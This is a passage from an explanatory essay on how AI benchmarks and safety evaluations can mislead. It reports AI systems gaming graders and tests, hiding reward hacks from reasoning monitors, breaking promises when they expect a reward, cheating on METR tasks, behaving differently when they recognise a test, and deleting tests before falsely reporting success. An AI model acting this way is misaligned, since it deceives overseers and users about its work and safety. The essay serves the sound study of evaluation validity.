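| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 | 91% |

A laboratory that chose the model that scored 6 would probably do much worse than one that chose a model that scored 4. Searching more models makes this more likely, because a larger search finds more of the rare errors.

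In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result about training. If the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was before training, even if developers apply the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors. But a bug that lets a model get full marks without doing the work is a huge error, and the model can learn to exploit it during training.

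### Developers who choose what to publish

The same arithmetic applies when a company tests many versions of a model and publishes one result. For years, Chatbot Arena was the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Visitors typed a request, saw replies from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site turned the votes into ratings with a formula closely related to the Rasch model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best rating. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Errors of roughly this size occur in practice. When Singh and colleagues submitted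 the same model twice under different names, its two ratings were 17 points apart.

Real versions aren't equally good, so a company that picks the highest-rated one is selecting partly for quality and partly for luck. Users benefit from that quality only if the company releases the version it picked. Meta advertised a second-place rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked 32nd.

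*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the site gave some companies far more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with published weights shared about 30%. To test the effect of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score didn't improve. They interpreted this as overfitting to the site. That seems likely, though a model can also get better at answering what visitors ask without learning the college subjects that MMLU covers.

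LMArena, which runs the site, had already tightened its policies after the Llama 4 episode. It disputed several of the calculations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and argued that submitting more versions isn't unfair to rivals. It was receptive to a fairer way of choosing which models visitors see. The paper also called for a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores, but LMArena refused to publish ratings of unreleased models because outsiders couldn't try them. That refusal protects companies' plans, but readers can't tell whether a company picked its published rating from two versions or 27.

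### Training against a grader

Companies choose among dozens of versions of a model, but training searches far more widely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any flaw in the grader is therefore a possible way to get a higher score.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for hacking also applied to the written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer hacking or by leaving the hacks out of its reasoning.

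During the run, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. A developer who counted only the words would have recorded a large improvement. But the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks increased about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

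Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The exact figures may not carry over to other companies' models. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

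A subtler worry is that training teaches a model to do whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards helpful answers, a model that aims for high scores will behave like one that aims to be helpful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. The measure is the gap between the copies:

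$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where $R$ is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Teaching it only the grader's preference wouldn't have worked, because it might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt was unreliable too, since capable models sometimes recognised the set-up as a test.

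Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, later snapshots followed the grader's preferences more. The gaps in how closely they followed other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

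They then tried a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If an evaluator had tested both snapshots only while they believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late one would have looked more honest, because it would have kept its promise 91% of the time and the early one 76%. Yet the late snapshot's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a good mark. That ranking would be correct when the model expects a reward for honesty but wrong when it expects a reward for results.

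There are good reasons to trust the measurement itself. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short coding tasks the method identified the right party each time. In an open model that others had trained to hack its rewards, the average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, reports a much smaller change in a second such model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. But the results cover a narrow set of tasks, and the o3 snapshots weren't the model that OpenAI released.

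Safety training may remove the problem or only its visible signs. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, in a test that gives models a reason to falsify records, the late snapshot falsified them 95.2% of the time and the released o3 only 0.7%. The share of replies with reasoning about how the test would be graded or overseen also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down. Given Google's experience with its penalty, the drop in written reasoning is weak evidence for the first explanation.

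### When the model under test cheats

A model can also exploit a benchmark during the test, without help from its developer. This has affected the time horizon that the nonprofit METR estimates for new models, which is one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One task, according to Understanding AI, involves writing custom graphics chip code for a program that handles trade executions, without losing any of the program's functions,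 which takes human programmers about eight hours.

The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. In the formula that METR set out in March 2026, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 11.3 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is only about 2.8 hours. Someone who needs dependable work should therefore pay more attention to the 80% figure.

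In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
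|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest estimate is more than 20 times as long.

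Each treatment of cheating suits a different purpose. An employer who wants work done within the rules should count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to work is no use. But this gives a poor estimate of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets around this test, which could interest a security team but has little to do with writing software. Discarding the runs avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

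METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, and concluded that it couldn't fully automate AI research. Some of this evidence wasn't public, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less cheating, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

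By November 2026, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's original plot showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, the difference between the lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 18 months of progress.

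The progress is uneven, which bears on Goodhart's law. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where software can check the answer, and those are also the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark. Gains on these tasks can be real and still poorly predict performance on work that needs judgement, because training has focused much more on checkable tasks.

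### Secret tests, fresh items and several measures

Keeping the items secret prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lucky result. Suppose 27 versions of a model would each average 80% on secret tests of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. The highest score will be about 82.5%. The evaluator can remove this bias by retesting the winner on items that weren't used to choose it. In the earlier example, the model that scored 3 would average 1.5 on such a test, which is its expected quality.

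The ImageNet re-test suggests that reusing a test may also do less damage than statisticians fear, since the order of the models barely changed after years of open competition. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding wrong answer keys or faulty scorers. A reasonable compromise is to publish old items after replacing them, so that people can inspect them once they no longer affect anyone's ranking. Evaluators have to secure the test environment as well as the questions, because a secret answer key is of little use if the model can get at it while it works.

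Replacing items keeps a test useful as models improve, but it can change what the scores mean. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, although the models themselves had not changed. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Anyone who compared an old score with a new one would have mistaken part of the revision's effect for progress, so evaluators need to run some older models on every new edition.

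Many new benchmarks also saturate quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 42.9% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. New items also don't help much against training on the test task, because a model trained on thousands of multiple-choice exams will be prepared for a new one.

Using several measures makes it harder to raise a score by luck or by a trick that works on only one test. Suppose the company averages four tests of the same quality, with independent errors of the size used earlier. A model with an average of 3 then has an expected quality of 2.4, instead of 1.5 with a single test. But if all four tests use the same faulty scorer and so have the same errors, the expected quality is still 1.5. The tests therefore need different scorers and formats.

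A combined score can become a target too. Developers will look for the component that is easiest to improve. A company facing a cap on capability would have a reason to look weaker, which is a risk for OpenAI's proposed limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well models predict text. Keeping at least one measure out of both training and model selection helps. Google could detect the effect of its penalty because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. If it had tracked only the words the penalty discouraged, it would have seen only the improvement.

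### When optimisation brings real improvement

Developers can still reasonably train for a measure. If a hospital trains a chatbot on the questions its patients ask, and pharmacists mark its replies to new questions of the same kind, a better mark is most of what the hospital wanted. Goodhart's law causes little trouble when the measure is close to the outcome itself, but more when a test of 200 blunt requests is used to measure harmlessness.

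Even with an imperfect measure, optimisation usually helps at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then generated many replies to each prompt, kept the one that a smaller model rated highest, and checked how the large model rated it. The improvement in the large model's rating followed

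$$G(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected replies have moved from the original model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of optimising and $\beta$ is how quickly it wears off. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. At $d = 3$, or the best of about 22,000, a quarter of the gain has gone, although the smaller model's rating is still rising. The experiment used one reward model to judge another, so the exact curve may not describe human preferences. But it gives a developer a practical question to ask, which is how much further to push.

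The developer can't find the peak by watching the score it is optimising. It needs a better measure, usually a slower or more expensive one, and must use it sparingly so that it doesn't become a target too. The company could check its refusal training by having people review a random sample of real conversations from before and after the training. If the test score rises from 98% to 99.5% and harmful answers become rarer in the sample, the training made the model safer. If only the score rises, the company should look at what the model has learned about the test.

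## Whether models behave in tests as they do in use

A model that refuses 98% of the company's 200 requests may refuse a different share of the harmful requests that customers send. Customers may ask for different things, or the model may recognise the 200 requests as a test and change its replies. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* treats these as separate problems, because a model can mistake a test for real use even when the test is a poor match for the job. For example, the company could test the model on realistic English messages and then release it in Brazil, where most customers would write in Portuguese. A model that thinks it is being watched can be more careful or more polite, but it can't solve harder equations as a result, so recognising a test especially affects tests of how a model tends to behave.

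### Simulating a release

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers described a way to test a model without writing any test requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reuse conversations that people have already had with an older model:

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
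2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

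Suppose a student asked the older model for an essay outline and then for three sources. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the older model's outline, and answers the request for sources. The grader then checks whether the new model made any of them up. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how the student would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their forecasts.

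Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use, and nobody has to guess what users will ask. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done.

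### How good the forecasts were

The main trial was GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues changed their method after its release but fixed the forecasts before looking at its real rates. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
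| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation very accurately predicted the rate of lying about tools, which more than tripled between the two models. Nobody could have predicted that increase from GPT-5.2's record alone. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, 21 times the predicted rate.

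For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Both methods made predictions for nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

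Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong were on extremism, where every model's unsafe rate on these prompts was 0.0%, so they couldn't predict any change. They were right in seven of the other ten cases, so a larger set of prompts about extremism might have narrowed the gap with the simulation. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

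Forecast and real rates also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any sensible forecast would put the two in the right order. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

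The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but overall it didn't. Although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average error was slightly worse on the measure they had chosen in advance. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. That pattern is encouraging, since a developer mainly needs warning of large changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and the simulation can predict a large improvement that doesn't happen, as it did for calculator hacking.

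The simulation also predicted rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of the nine categories where both gave an estimate. It had been more accurate in eight before the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the difficult prompts. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they don't treat the final comparison as confirmation of their hypothesis.

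The check after release can't expose the grader's mistakes, because the same grader marks both the simulated and the real replies. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they warn that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. Since the messages came from GPT-5.4's real use, a large difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated conditions. They also compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written for GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed how much the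 change in messages affected the results.

The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the researchers had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed it. This is good news for the method, because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will type. But they still have to show that the fix works on a new release.

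Agents are harder to simulate, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. If a new model opens a file that the older model never opened, the old record doesn't contain the result. Running the new model on the real system would risk the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing,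 when it had all of it.

GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real coding sessions. This result is more useful than evidence that a simulation is convincing, because a convincing simulation could still miss rare failures. Neither result shows what will happen when a model gains a new ability. For example, if a model becomes able to manage people's bank accounts, last month's conversations will contain very few requests to do so.

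### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare harm by chance. If a harm occurs in a share $p$ of replies, the probability that it never appears in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 100,000 replies is harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be about 3 per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same figure as the rate at which a harm has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. At that rate, a billion replies would include about 30,000 harmful ones.

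The upper bound on the failure rate falls only in proportion to the sample size. A company trying to rule out rates above one in 10 million would need about 30 million clean replies. Williams and colleagues use the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound for 100,000 clean replies doubles from 3 to 6 per 100,000.

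Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are harder still, because nobody has written instructions for grading them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, so they ruled out new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000. The evidence for that assumption is thin, consisting of one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had been using it.

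Evaluators can use fewer samples if they sample more heavily where harm is likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that dangerous chemistry comes up in 1% of conversations, and that the model could give instructions for a nerve agent only in those. If the company simulates 100,000 such conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate within that 1% is at most about 3 per 100,000, so the overall rate is at most about 3 per 10 million. An ordinary random sample would need 10 million replies without a failure to establish the same limit. The calculation fails if someone can get the same instructions by asking for a short story, because the company would have classified that conversation as fiction rather than chemistry.

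Difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen, but they are still useful because they can reveal failures that a random sample would almost never contain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or its belief about what the test is for. Most tests are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked which came from tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of ordinary tests, usually by their format, such as an exam-style question. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because a user was trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork.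 It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so 26.8% of the time in tests of *scheming* (a model's secret pursuit of its own aims), 1.2% of the time in tests of reward hacking, and 0.018% of the time in real conversations.

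A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, and there is some evidence for this. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed models' awareness of a test and less common when they induced it. A score from a test that the model recognises can therefore make the model look safer than it is.

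But a model may also guess wrongly what the test is for. Suppose an agent obeys a "do not edit" warning 90% of the time in real work. In 40% of test runs, it guesses that the examiners want to see whether it can finish the job by any means, and then it obeys only half the time. Its score will be $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 74\%$, which makes it look less safe than it is. If it had always guessed that the test was about warnings, it might have scored 99%. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

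Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, although the opposite gap is more expected. The models worked as agents on long tasks in which they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

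That pattern could have other causes, so they also changed what the models were told. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Stating the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect statements moving them in opposite directions. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article about the experiment by the consultancy SEIKOURI, gives figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The second description may have led the model to treat the warnings as planted text that it should ignore.

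The 92% isn't the model's true rate of safe behaviour either, because telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to giving it the answer. The experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change a score a great deal, but not that they account for the whole gap between tests and use. Some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty, since a warning that evaluators write to be tempting to ignore may be harder to obey than most warnings an agent encounters in use.

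Other experiments also suggest that a model's behavior depends on what it takes the purpose of a test to be. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on prompts from a safety dataset. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model suspected a test would have grouped these cases together.

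One small experiment seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning a test makes no difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated almost as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%). The results may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work on one task, but they give some reason not to assume that a new model will react to tests as the last one did.

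Developers can measure how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices without finding out how it changes the model's score. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without one, readers don't know how to adjust the audit's results. If a model recognised every test but still behaved as it would in use, its scores would be sound.

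Reading a model's output isn't a reliable way to detect evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model can change its behaviour without mentioning a test, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has done so with no trace in its written reasoning. According to the survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, evaluators can make tests more realistic, keep information about them out of training data, or suppress awareness inside the model. Suppression is the hardest of these to interpret if it treats all awareness alike, because it might remove a mistaken belief about the test in one case and a correct one in another.

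### What outsiders can check

Simulating a release requires recent conversations, which companies keep private. Sheahan and Carroll therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

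The results are useful but rough. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 incidents per 100,000 replies could mean a real rate anywhere from 1 to 110. WildChat was somewhat better at comparing models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each behaviour separately, the predicted and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Ranking this way avoids the problem with the correlation of 0.91, because it doesn't compare common behaviours with rare ones. The public conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although they were written before anyone knew about the behaviour.

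Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Agents are a much bigger problem, because errors for the six behaviours most closely connected with using tools or doing long tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves over hours of editing code.

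Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a language model found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of those models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings correlated at 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, the correlation doesn't show that everyday chats reveal which models are prone to serious deception.

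Outsiders can sometimes study coding agents' real work directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Evaluators can't compare these figures with ChatGPT's rates, because a session contains many replies and gives a model many chances to misbehave. But they can use the figures to check a laboratory test. A test in which an agent never misrepresents its work is missing something if the agent does so in 2% of real sessions.

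### How far test behaviour carries over

The most direct evidence would come from several companies publishing forecasts before they release a model, then scoring them against how the model behaves in use. OpenAI has come close, but it changed its method after GPT-5.4's release, and all its results concern its own models. Each forecast should be compared with the assumption that nothing will change, since a method that can't beat that assumption adds nothing to what a developer could learn from last month's records. The forecasts should also cover agents, and someone outside the company should check a sample of the grader's decisions.

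Forecasts alone wouldn't explain why a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. To find the cause, researchers could present the same real situation in several ways: exactly as it happened, rewritten to look like an exam, and with a true or false statement of the exam's purpose. If behaviour differs from real use even in the unaltered version, the simulation is at fault. If it differs only in the exam version, the format is at fault. Varying the stated purpose would show how much behaviour depends on what the model infers the examiner wants. Researchers would have to repeat this with each generation of models, given how differently Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted to one added line.

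It also matters whether improving a score improves behaviour in use. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI paused internal use of the agent and built new tests from the failures it had observed. The company reports that models that improved on these tests later behaved more safely in real work. This is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI also changed its training and monitoring in the same period, so it is hard to know how much the tests contributed. A stronger study would improve two copies of a model on different tests and compare how they behave in use.

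Outsiders can't do most of this without access to a company's records. In November 2026, Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The staff will report their findings to both the company and the public, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

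## Whether high scores show what people can do with a model

High scores don't by themselves show what people can do with a model, because that also depends on the people. A hospital's chatbot may answer patients as it did in tests, with nearly all its answers right, and still leave them no better off because they omit a symptom or ignore good advice. Similarly, a model may answer questions about viruses well, but whether it makes a beginner more dangerous also depends on the beginner. Researchers measure such effects with randomised trials, in which they give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do.

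### Patients with a well-informed chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a scenario and imagined being the patient, for example a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action in each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. Three groups each got help from one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

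When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in no more than about 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in no more than about 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as these people, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

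Relevant conditions dropped out at two points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names a relevant condition when it has the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one at the end | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The first drop happened partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

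The second drop happened between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were right. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since anyone who shortens a list will sometimes cut a correct item, but the participants also had no good way to tell which items to cut.

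Command R+ did worst of the three models when tested alone but had the highest rate in conversation. The intervals overlap, so this may be due to chance. Even so, a hospital that chose a model by its solo score could not have been sure of getting the one that helped patients most.

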